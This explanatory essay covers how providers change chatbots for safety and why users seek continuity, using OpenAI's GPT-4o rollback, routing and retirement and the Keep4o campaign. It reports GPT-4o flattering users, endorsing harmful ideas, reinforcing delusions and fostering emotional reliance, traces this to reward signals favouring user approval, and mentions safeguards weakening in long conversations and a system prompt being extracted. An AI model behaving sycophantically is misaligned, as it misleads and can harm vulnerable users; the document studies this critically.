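# When AI models are changed for safety and users want them kept as they were

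## How providers change a chatbot, and what can stay the same

An AI chatbot is a service that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Companies change their chatbots often, sometimes for safety. A provider may make its chatbot flatter people less, discourage them from relying on it in place of friends, or stop giving dangerous answers. Users who had come to depend on the chatbot for work or company sometimes complain that the provider has taken away something that mattered to them. The main cases are GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI offered in ChatGPT until February 2026, and Replika, a companion chatbot (one meant for friendship, romance or emotional support), whose users protested in 2023.

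A safety-motivated change is one that a provider makes to a model or its availability to reduce harm to users or others. It can conflict with a continuity claim, which is a user's claim that an AI they rely on should stay available, stay the same, or change only on fair terms. How much they conflict depends on what the provider alters.

### Where a chatbot's manner comes from

A chatbot's replies come from a model, a computer system that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. One product can run several models. ChatGPT, which had a billion weekly users according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), lets paying customers choose among some of its models from a menu.

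Pre-training gives a model its general command of language. Its manner, values and refusals come mostly from a later stage, post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual steps. The company first trains the model on a broad set of ideal answers, some written by people and some by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might score correctness, another safety, and another whether users like the answer.

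The weight of each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. In an invented example, a company trains a model on a weighted sum of two scores, accuracy and user approval. A blunt answer gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80% of the weight, the blunt answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.66. If accuracy carries 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though nobody instructed it to flatter.

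These effects are also hard to confine. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward signal meant to encourage ChatGPT's former "Nerdy" style also encouraged mentions of goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". During training, however, mentions of the creatures also increased at nearly the same rate in replies where the style was switched off. This quirk was harmless, but a provider that trains one trait up or down can evidently change others by accident, and there is no obvious reason why warmth or humour would be exempt.

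The other main influence on a chatbot's manner is the system prompt, the instructions that a provider gives the model before the user's messages. In the Nerdy prompt, for instance, the provider told the chatbot to be a playful mentor and to undercut pretension. The system prompt steers the habits that the model learned in post-training to suit a particular product.

Disputes over a chatbot's manner often involve sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's good. If a woman writes that she is furious with her sister for forgetting her birthday and plans to cut her off, a sycophantic reply tells her that she is right and deserves better, without asking why her sister might have forgotten. OpenAI uses the term this broadly, to cover replies that fuel anger or urge impulsive acts as well as flattery.

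Emotional reliance describes the user more than the model, though a model can encourage it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes it as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A man who stops returning his friends' calls because the chatbot is easier company fits this description, but merely enjoying the chatbot is not enough. OpenAI now trains its models to respond kindly when a user says they prefer talking to an AI over people, to add that AI is no replacement for people, and to ask what makes these conversations feel easier.

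### What a provider can alter

The least noticeable change is a new round of post-training under the same name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year without changing its name. Two versions with the same name can differ a lot. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* reports that GPT-5's score on emotional reliance, where higher is better, rose from 0.507 in the version of 15 August 2025 to 0.976 in the version of 3 October. OpenAI had picked the test conversations for their difficulty, so an ordinary user would have noticed less change than the scores suggest. But for someone who talked to GPT-5 about loneliness, the October model was a different conversation partner from the August one. One name can even cover two versions at once. In August 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chat but left the version in Work and Codex, its tools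 for longer tasks and for programming, unchanged.

Users rely on the provider to tell them about such an update. OpenAI did not announce GPT-4o's April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and afterwards it promised to announce subtle updates too. Its *Model Release Notes* now record changes as small as a March 2026 revision that cut teaser-like phrases from GPT-5.3 Instant. The entries can be late, however. In one dated 4 February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that on 10 January it had shortened the time one of its models spends thinking on the Standard and Light settings, and had mistakenly done the same on the Extended setting.

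Without a reliable record of changes, users have to guess whether a model has changed. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a computational study of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, found that about 22% of the discussions of models involved reports that a companion's personality had drifted while the version stayed the same. Some of those users may have noticed an unannounced change, and others may have seen the ordinary randomness of a model's replies. Nobody outside the company can easily tell which.

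Only the provider can undo new post-training, by replacing the new version with the earlier one (a rollback). In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a snapshot (a fixed, dated version) of its model o4-mini less than a week after releasing it, because its monitoring tools had detected a rise in flagged content.

Editing the system prompt is quicker because it needs no training, and a provider can reverse an edit in minutes. OpenAI edited the prompt in April 2025 as its first remedy for GPT-4o's flattery, before the rollback, and in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Users do not normally see the text. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, could compare the old and new GPT-4o prompts only because another user had extracted both. The old one included an instruction to adapt to the user's "tone and preference". Users can sometimes counter an edit with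 custom instructions, which can be up to 5,000 characters long on paid plans. OpenAI once let users undo an edit themselves by publishing a command that removes the line it had added to Codex's instructions to suppress the goblins.

Routing leaves the chosen model in place but sends some messages to a different one. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router for sensitive and emotional topics. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reposted by Willison (2025) that the system might switch mid-chat to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Each switch applied to a single message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. It did not notify users who didn't ask, The Decoder reported, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* added that users could not turn the router off.

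Providers also route for reasons of cost and quality. A subscriber on ChatGPT's $200 plan who uses up the week's allowance of GPT-6 Pro drops automatically to GPT-5.6, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Until September 2026, ChatGPT could also move Plus and Pro subscribers to a more deliberate mode when a question seemed to need it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record the end of that practice, so users now decide how long the model should think. The service can still switch automatically "for safety purposes".

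A provider can also remove a feature while keeping the model. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy style in March 2026, saying that it wanted simpler options and better responses, and moved the people who had chosen it to the default personality. In September it announced that it would retire custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions, and promised a way to move them to another format. Users cannot restore a lost feature, but they may be able to rebuild part of it. Somebody who misses Nerdy could paste in the old prompt, much of which OpenAI has published. The result would probably fall short of the original, because the style came partly from reward signals used in training, and a prompt cannot reproduce their effect.

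Retirement ends access to a model, either in a product or for the developers who build on it. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it made no change for developers at that time (OpenAI, 2026). Retirement is the most visible of these changes because the model's name disappears from the menu, and providers usually give notice. OpenAI gave 90 days' notice for its o3 model, 30 for GPT-4.5 and about two weeks for GPT-4o. Only the provider can reverse a retirement, and only for as long as it keeps the model. OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4o once, in 2025, and brought it back.

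Most of these examples had little to do with safety. Providers use the same tools to save money, shorten answers and protect people, and one update may do several of these things. The August 2026 revision of GPT-5.6 Sol reduced the formatting and made the model more likely to correct users when agreeing would not help them. A subscriber who liked the first change but resented the second could not get one without the other.

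### What it would mean for a chatbot to stay the same

People who ask for continuity may want the same model to stay available, the same behaviour from whichever model they use, or their memory and history (the saved notes and past conversations that a chatbot draws on when it replies) to carry over. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has shown users which of these records helped shape an answer, though OpenAI warns that the display may be incomplete.

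Any one of the three can stay the same while the other two change. Suppose a man has talked to one chatbot about his divorce most evenings for a year, and likes it because it is gentle.

- The provider rewrites the system prompt, and the replies turn brisk. He has also cleared his saved memories and old chats. He still has the same model, but neither its old manner nor any record of the year.
- The provider retires the model and trains its successor to be just as gentle. He meets the successor through a new account. The behaviour has lasted, while the model and the history are gone.
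- The provider retires the model and moves his conversations to a brisker successor. The history is all there, and the model and the manner are not.

OpenAI did something close to the last case when it retired GPT-4o. It kept old conversations in people's accounts and set them to continue on newer models.

A model's name is a poor guide to whether the model has changed. The August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 had the same name. ChatGPT's menu used to offer an option called Latest. When GPT-6 arrived, OpenAI moved everyone who had picked Latest to the new model, while those who had picked GPT-5.6 Sol by name kept it. Choosing a model by name therefore protects users from having it replaced, but not from updates made under the same name, as GPT-5.6 Sol's users had found out two months earlier.

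The model, the prompt and the memory are not wholly independent in practice, because what a chatbot remembers about a person affects how it talks to them. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence of a general effect. A user who loses their history may find that the chatbot talks to them differently, even with the same model and prompt.

A provider can often give users time to adjust, or keep their conversations, without giving up anything on safety. Preserving behaviour is harder, because safety changes are usually meant to alter it. The woman who was angry with her sister may have valued the chatbot because it always took her side, which she would call loyalty and the provider calls sycophancy. Saving her chats or keeping the model's name on the menu does not help her. What, if anything, does the provider owe her when it believes the trait she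 wants kept is doing harm?

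## Two changes to GPT-4o and the reasons given for them

A provider's obligations to its users depend partly on why it changed the model. A company has a better excuse for withdrawing a chatbot suddenly if the chatbot is hurting people than if the company wants to save money. But most companies have several reasons at once and choose which to publish. OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o shows how hard those reasons can be to separate. In April 2025 the company undid an update that had made the model flatter people. From August 2025 it withdrew the model itself in stages, and for most of those stages it did not mention safety.

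### How to tell whether safety was the reason

Whether a change is safety-motivated turns on the provider's aim, so a sincere attempt that fails still counts, and a cost cut that happens to protect people does not. If a company switches its chatbot off overnight to save electricity, some users may sleep better, but the company did not do it for them. Outsiders cannot observe an aim and have to infer it. Four questions help:

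- What reason did the provider give at the time?
- Does the change act on the trait that does the harm?
- Would the provider have made the change anyway, to save money or simplify the product?
- Did harm fall afterwards?

A company's stated reasons for changing a model are easy to find, but the company can shape them to suit its interests. A company that has just embarrassed itself benefits from talking about safety. A company facing lawsuits over a model has a motive to keep quiet, because plaintiffs could use an admission that the model was dangerous. Reasons a company gives before or during a change deserve more trust than those it gives later, when it knows how the public reacted.

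How well a change fits the harm is harder to fake. If the harm is flattery, training the model to flatter less is a closer fit than withdrawing it, which also removes everything else about the model.

How much difference safety made depends on what the provider would have done anyway. Suppose a company would have retired a model in June to save money, but worries about harm led it to act in February. Safety then explains four months of the users' loss, and cost explains the rest. Users who want to contest the decision need to know which reason they are disputing.

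Whether a change reduced harm is the weakest evidence of the provider's motive, because well-meant changes often fail. It can still be a clue to motive, since a provider that cares about a harm will usually measure it and try again if the first attempt falls short. The result matters more for deciding whether the change was worth what users lost.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI told users in its release notes that GPT-4o would be better at deciding when to save a memory and at handling science and engineering problems, and would guide conversations more actively. People noticed its praise instead. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes a model that endorsed harmful ideas, and The Decoder describes a massive backlash against its absurd flattery.

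OpenAI had combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually marks a real fault, but people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The earlier invented example of accuracy and approval scores shows how that can happen.

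OpenAI ran extensive checks before release, but none tested whether the model could harm a well-meaning user by agreeing with them. The offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, covered maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. The safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly dealt with harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, but also covered high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

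Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users who received it seemed to like it, but this was weak evidence that the update was good for them, because people tend to like flattery. The test relied on much the same measure, user approval, that had caused the trouble in training.

Experienced staff also talked to each model before launch, which OpenAI calls a vibe check. By OpenAI's account, some expert testers thought that the model felt "slightly off" and some worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. In a New York Times investigation, reprinted by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that users preferred the candidate model, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to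 it daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off. According to The Decoder's summary of the same investigation, the team found HH too sycophantic, and management approved it to put engagement first. In both accounts, managers overruled people whose job was to notice such problems. They misjudged a vague warning if OpenAI's account is right, but if the newspaper's is right, they had a specific warning and let daily use outweigh it.

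OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the update's effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

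In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let people choose among several default personalities. On 2 May it also promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good, and to add tests for sycophancy to its launch checks. It would also publish the known limitations of each update and invite some volunteers to try versions early.

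Most of the evidence suggests that OpenAI rolled back the update for safety. In its release note of 29 April, the company said it was doing so because the responses were overly agreeable, and by 2 May it was linking them to mental health, over-reliance and risky behaviour. The rollback removed the trait, along with whatever the update had improved in memory and science. It brought no obvious saving, and OpenAI lost a version that people came back to more often. But the company was also facing public ridicule, and it might well have withdrawn such an embarrassing update even if nobody had been at risk. It first focused on replies that were unsettling and disingenuous, which is a complaint about quality as much as safety.

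GPT-4o remained sycophantic after the rollback. The Decoder noted that the restored March version was sycophantic too, and Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, reported that ten months later GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model.

Users' wish for continuity hardly conflicted with safety here, because most complaints were about the update itself and the rollback restored the GPT-4o they knew. OpenAI and The Decoder describe protests against the update and none against its removal. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, dates a petition to keep GPT-4o available to April 2025, but the petition asked OpenAI to keep the model as an option in ChatGPT and for developers, which the rollback did not threaten. Some people probably did miss the flattering version, since users in the A/B test had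 preferred it, but they had known it for only a few days. Had OpenAI left it running for a year, the same rollback would have taken away something people had built habits around.

### Removal and return, August 2025

GPT-4o's withdrawal took much longer. These are the main steps, with the reasons that OpenAI gave in its announcements, release notes and list of planned shutdowns:

| Date | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
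|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT while launching GPT-5 | A simpler product with one automatic system |
| Within days | Brought GPT-4o back for paying users | Users needed time and liked its warmth |
| September 2025 | Began routing some sensitive messages to other models | Better replies to people in distress |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Little use, and better successors |
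| 17 February 2026 | Withdrew chatgpt-4o-latest from developers | None on its list of shutdowns |
| 23 October 2026 | Shut down the oldest GPT-4o snapshot for developers | Reliability and a simpler choice of models |
| 14 January 2027 (planned) | Shut down the last two main snapshots | None |

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o without warning, when it launched GPT-5 and took the older models off the ChatGPT menu. It presented GPT-5 as a way to simplify ChatGPT into a single system that switched automatically between kinds of answer. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) records that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Some users had lost a way of working, and others something closer to a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety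 and depression.

Three days later, on Sunday 10 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4o would return and that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on in their work. Only paying subscribers got GPT-4o back. Altman told them that OpenAI would watch usage before deciding how long to keep the older models, 量子位 reported. OpenAI also promised "plenty of notice" before withdrawing GPT-4o again, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users*.

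Safety does not seem to have motivated OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August, and was at most a welcome side effect. OpenAI had already described GPT-5 as less sycophantic, so it knew of a safety advantage, but it justified the switch by simplicity and reversed it within days when users complained. If OpenAI had removed GPT-4o because it considered the model dangerous, it probably would not have restored it so quickly to the people most attached to it.

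On 26 August the company gave that side effect more prominence. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published after reports of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, credited GPT-5 with reducing sycophancy and unhealthy emotional reliance, and with over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. By then, anyone with a subscription could use GPT-4o again. The comparison gave OpenAI a good reason to prefer GPT-5 and might have explained the removal of GPT-4o, but OpenAI published it nearly three weeks after that removal.

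### The routing dispute

OpenAI next tried to limit the harm GPT-4o could do without removing it. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025), dated 2 September, announced that some sensitive conversations, such as those in which the company's system detected signs of acute distress, would soon be sent to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI explained that reasoning models had followed its safety guidelines more consistently in testing and were harder to manipulate. A week earlier, it had admitted that its safeguards could weaken over long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that it should have withheld.

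The row began later that month, when subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o found other models answering some of their messages. Nick Turley's statement of 27 September, which Willison reposted, described the router's trigger more broadly, as "sensitive and emotional topics". That would include a man telling GPT-4o that he misses his late mother, though he may be in no danger. Users accused OpenAI of treating adults like children, as TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*. Some started a new petition asking the company to stop passing off another model as GPT-4o. On 3 October OpenAI began sending these messages to GPT-5 Instant instead of a slower model, because GPT-5 Instant, which it had retrained to recognise distress better, did as well on them.

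Routing has the clearest safety motive of OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o. The company announced the purpose in advance and aimed the change at risky moments, leaving GPT-4o to answer everything else. Routing did nothing to simplify the product, and it was unlikely to save money because it switched people to slower reasoning models. It is harder to establish whether routing reduced harm, since better replies in OpenAI's tests may not have led to better outcomes for users.

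Whether or not OpenAI intended it, routing also gave subscribers who chose GPT-4o for its conversation about feelings less reason to choose it, because they now got a different model in just those conversations. This is relevant to the figure OpenAI cited four months later.

### The retirement of February 2026

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that retiring old models would let it concentrate on those most people used. It also said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered the warmth and creative help that people had missed in August. Users could pick a tone such as Friendly or adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm, using controls that grew out of OpenAI's promise of more personalisation after the April rollback. OpenAI did not mention safety as a reason. In the same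 post it promised fewer unnecessary refusals, less preachy answers and progress towards a version of ChatGPT for adults.

OpenAI officials gave another reason in internal meetings, according to a Wall Street Journal report that To Vima republished. They said they were scrapping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain, and that they preferred to move users to safer alternatives. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reported this alongside the official explanation of declining use. The Journal relied on unnamed people briefed on the decision. Its account is compatible with what OpenAI said in public, since it gives the potential for harm as only part of the reason.

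The report fits what some staff had been saying openly. In November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", meaning roughly that its behaviour fell short of what its makers ought to want, and hoped that it would "die soon". Roon later deleted the post, which is recorded in Wu's account. VentureBeat reported a fuller case from an OpenAI employee it named as Terre, who thought that training on human ratings had made GPT-4o especially prone to sycophancy, mirroring users' emotions and reinforcing delusions, and that these traits could look like care in the short term. Terre's opinion was not company policy, but it shows that the safety case against GPT-4o was circulating at OpenAI well before the announcement.

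The usage figure is weaker evidence of low demand than it seems. Only people who paid at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat, To Vima reported. If 5% of users paid (an invented proportion), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. That 0.1% could also be hundreds of thousands of people. Campaigners who started a petition on 2 February complained that ChatGPT had for months been switching people to GPT-5 automatically, and that anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand. OpenAI had therefore helped to produce the low figure it cited. But the criterion was not new, since Altman had said in August that usage would decide how long the older models stayed.

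OpenAI would almost certainly have retired GPT-4o at some point even without any worry about harm. On the same day, it retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT, 190 days after launching it, although it considered that model safer on emotional reliance. It retired GPT-5.1 in March and GPT-5.5 in October. GPT-4o had lasted 641 days in ChatGPT, 451 of them as the default, which Wu counts as the longest run of any default model after the original one. Keeping old models available also takes money and attention. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* lists the burdens of each extra model as customer support, evaluation, safety monitoring and a more cluttered menu. A provider has to keep monitoring an old model for as long as it offers it, and a model that causes more trouble costs more to keep. The wish to save money and the wish to prevent harm can therefore lead to the same decision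 and be hard to tell apart, even for people inside the company.

The pattern of who kept access also fits more than one reason. Business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o inside custom GPTs until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and developers kept the dated snapshots. This would make sense if OpenAI was worried mainly about vulnerable people confiding in a consumer chatbot, because people seldom confide in a tool for summarising contracts. It would make equal sense as a courtesy to organisations whose software would otherwise break.

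The short notice is odd whether OpenAI retired GPT-4o for safety or for housekeeping. ChatGPT users got 15 days, though Altman had promised plenty of notice. Developers who used chatgpt-4o-latest got 91, because OpenAI told them on 18 November 2025 that it would withdraw that version on 17 February. Platformer had argued in August that AI companies should give people at least several months, except where a model risked catastrophic harm. Such a risk would have justified haste, but OpenAI had not claimed one and had kept selling the model for six months after bringing it back. If the reason was housekeeping, nothing obvious prevented a longer notice period. Some users also disputed that the replacements were adequate. Three days before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users were revolting partly because they found the newer model cold.

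The most likely explanation is that cost and falling use would have ended GPT-4o before long, and that worry about harm affected the date and made OpenAI less willing to back down a second time. By then the company faced several lawsuits over the model, including seven filed together in November 2025, alleging that it manipulated users' emotions over long periods. Such lawsuits give a company reason to protect both its users and itself, and either reason would favour retiring the model. They may also explain why OpenAI did not mention safety, since it had little to gain from announcing that it had withdrawn GPT-4o for the faults that plaintiffs alleged. That is an inference, and safety may have gone unmentioned because a product team wrote the announcement and kept to what it knew.

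Leaving safety out of the stated reasons put users at a disadvantage, whatever the cause of the omission. They spent the two weeks before the retirement disputing the reasons they had been given, which were a percentage and the warmth of GPT-5.2. If the judgement that GPT-4o was unsafe contributed to the decision, users had no chance to challenge it and no evidence about their own risk to consider.

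### What remains of GPT-4o in December 2026

OpenAI offered several versions of GPT-4o through its API, the interface that lets developers' software send requests to its models, and has been closing them one by one. In the same week as the retirement, it closed chatgpt-4o-latest, the version that tracked the GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. That version mattered to campaigners because it was the closest to the model they remembered. In March 2025 OpenAI had said it planned to bring that month's improvements to a dated snapshot, a version that stays fixed. It had still not done so by August 2026, when Wu found that the newest fixed GPT-4o dated from November 2024. People who miss the GPT-4o of 2025 therefore cannot get it back through the API.

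OpenAI next shut down the oldest GPT-4o snapshot, from the model's launch in May 2024. It gave six months' notice in April 2026 in *Deprecations*, its list of models due for shutdown, citing reliability and a simpler choice of models for developers. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported that the shutdown took place on 23 October and included older versions of GPT-4 and o1.

Nine days before that, OpenAI had announced that the last two main snapshots, from August and November 2024, would close on 14 January 2027. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. This time it gave developers three months' notice, although its policy promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. OpenAI did not cite safety as the reason, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out that the entry gave no reason at all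 for the shorter notice. A thread on OpenAI's community forum that month included a complaint that the shutdown came "without required notice".

The circumstances suggest that the shutdown is routine. The same notice covers GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had promoted mainly for coding, and the smaller versions of both models. OpenAI also tells developers that they may in some cases be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. It would be strange to sell this if the company shut models down because they were dangerous. The January date still stood on 4 December, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026). Speech and transcription models with GPT-4o in their names are due to be shut down by the end of February.

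Keep4o, the campaign to save GPT-4o, is named after its hashtag and has outlasted most of the versions it set out to save. On 28 February 2026 more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, with several hundred paper cranes and messages about how the model had helped them. 量子位 reported that the petition begun in April 2025 had 23,930 signatures by 11 October. The campaign's only success was the model's return in August 2025, and its demands have shrunk over time. Campaigners first asked for the model back, then for OpenAI to stop substituting others for it, and then for OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that other people could run it. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation added a fallback request that OpenAI at least promise not to delete the weights if it has not decided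 whether to publish them. OpenAI had not replied by October.

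## What users ask for and what they lose

People who posted "keep 4o" wanted different things. Some wanted GPT-4o back on the ChatGPT menu, and others wanted more warning before OpenAI removed it, an honest explanation of why, or an end to being called addicts. OpenAI could have met several of these demands without keeping the model.

### The parts of a continuity claim

Wu made the fullest count of these demands, from 61,846 original X posts with the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. About 57,400 were clear enough to classify, and 27,560 made at least one specific demand. Wu sorted the demands into ten categories and allowed up to three per post, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The table lists eight parts of a continuity claim, each with Wu's closest figure.

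| What users ask for | What the provider would have to do | Can it do so and still make a safety change? | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Keep the model available in the app or to developers | Yes, unless the change is a retirement | 42% |
| Unchanged behaviour | Stop altering how the model replies, or undo the alterations | Not for the trait that does the harm | 21% |
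| Choice | Let users pick their model and refuse a switch | In part | 20% |
| Notice | Warn users and give them time to prepare | Usually | 12%, counted with replacement |
| An adequate replacement | Offer a successor that does what the old model did | Mostly | 12%, counted with notice |
| Preservation | Keep the old version, or let other people run it | It can keep the old version but not always release it | 4% |
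| Redress | Compensate users or otherwise repair the loss | Yes | 1% |
| Not being treated as ill | Stop portraying users as addicted or deluded | Yes | 13% |

The most common demand, in 46% of these posts, was for accountability. Wu counted posts that asked OpenAI to disclose and explain major changes, respond to complaints or take responsibility for the effects of its decisions, but not posts that only expressed general anger at the company. The table leaves out accountability because users can ask for it whether or not they get the model back. Another 12% of the posts made broader claims about rights and welfare, some of them on behalf of the AI.

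Posts that made other demands without asking for access to the model outnumbered those that asked only for access by about three to one (15,947 to 5,132). This may be partly because users had access to GPT-4o for most of the period, so they had more reason to complain about routing than about removal.

These figures come from people who joined a campaign, so they are weak evidence about GPT-4o's other users. They also count posts rather than people, and the 6,270 accounts averaged about ten posts each, so a few very active campaigners could strongly affect the results. GPT-4o mini coded the posts, and the checks on its coding are unfinished. So far Wu has tested only its coding of people's reasons, on a sample of 200 posts, where five language models and one human coder agreed moderately well. Nobody has yet run the same test on the demands. Coding errors are unlikely to explain the gap between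 46% and 1%, but they could easily explain the one between 21% and 20%.

### What a safety change has to refuse

A provider that changes a model for safety need only alter the harmful trait, and few users want every trait kept the same. Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, proposes that people recognise a long-term AI companion mainly by a few features, such as a familiar voice, a way of responding or a shared history, and can accept large changes to the rest. The theory concerns robots with bodies, and nobody has tested it directly. If it is right, a safety change will hurt users most when the harmful trait is also one of the features by which they recognise the companion.

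Wu's 21% probably overstates opposition to safety measures as such. The category covers objections to routing, system settings, safety mechanisms and limits on behaviour, so it could include a complaint that a new version is stiff as well as one about a suicide-prevention filter. People also seem to have objected more often out of disappointment with the result than on principle. In this category, people argued that no alternative was as good in 39% of posts and appealed to users' rights in 15%, compared with 50% of posts that asked for choice.

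If every user can decline a safety change, it protects only those who accept it, and the people most attached to the old behaviour are the most likely to decline. A provider can still offer choices that do not bring the risk back, such as letting people pick from several tones or letting adults opt out of a rule that exists to protect children. OpenAI's router gave users no such choice.

Advance notice conflicts with safety only when the delay would expose people to harm. A provider that believes its model is encouraging suicides has good reason not to keep it running for another 90 days, but it can still explain its decision on the day it acts. When the danger is slower or less certain, a few weeks' warning adds little risk and lets people save their conversations or try another service.

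A successor could in principle keep an old model's humour and patience while losing its flattery, but training that changes one trait tends to disturb others, as OpenAI found with its goblins. No safe successor will satisfy users who, like the woman angry with her sister, want a chatbot that takes their side.

Users who ask for a retired model to be preserved may want the provider to store its weights or to publish them. Storing the weights exposes nobody to the model, but publishing them would let anyone run it without the provider's safeguards. If the provider retired the model because it was dangerous, publishing the weights would defeat the purpose. Wu counts both requests in one category, which has only 976 posts.

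Redress does not threaten safety, because a company can refund a subscription and still keep the change that the customer objected to. Only 311 posts in Wu's count asked for compensation or a similar remedy, so few campaigners seem to have thought money could make up for their loss.

Users who ask not to be treated as ill are asking for a change in what a provider says about them, which need not weaken any safeguard. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a 2026 systematic review of what happens when people lose companion AIs or see them altered, partly supports these users. It reports that research has not established emotional dependency on companion AIs as a clinical disorder. A provider can call flattery a fault in its model without calling the people who liked it addicts. Routing makes this request harder to meet, because it can treat ordinary sadness as an emergency.

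### Work, attachment and the forced switch

Users had different reasons for minding the loss of GPT-4o, and the reason affects which remedies would help. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts with the #keep4o hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, when OpenAI first removed the model and then brought it back. Two researchers coded every post and agreed closely. About 13% expressed practical dependence, meaning the writer had built GPT-4o into their work or relied on it to get things done. About 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion, and 6% expressed both. Nearly three-fifths fitted none of the study's codes.

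One person in Lai's sample had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. Another wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The business owner might have managed with three months' warning and a capable substitute, but no successor could replace Rui, because on this view the companion was the model. Lai suggests that this is one reason the campaign focused on reversing OpenAI's decision. People can try to rebuild a companion on another service if they think of it as a character made of prompts and memories, but not if they think of it as GPT-4o. Wu's figures fit this explanation, since only 2% of classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives or ways of moving elsewhere.

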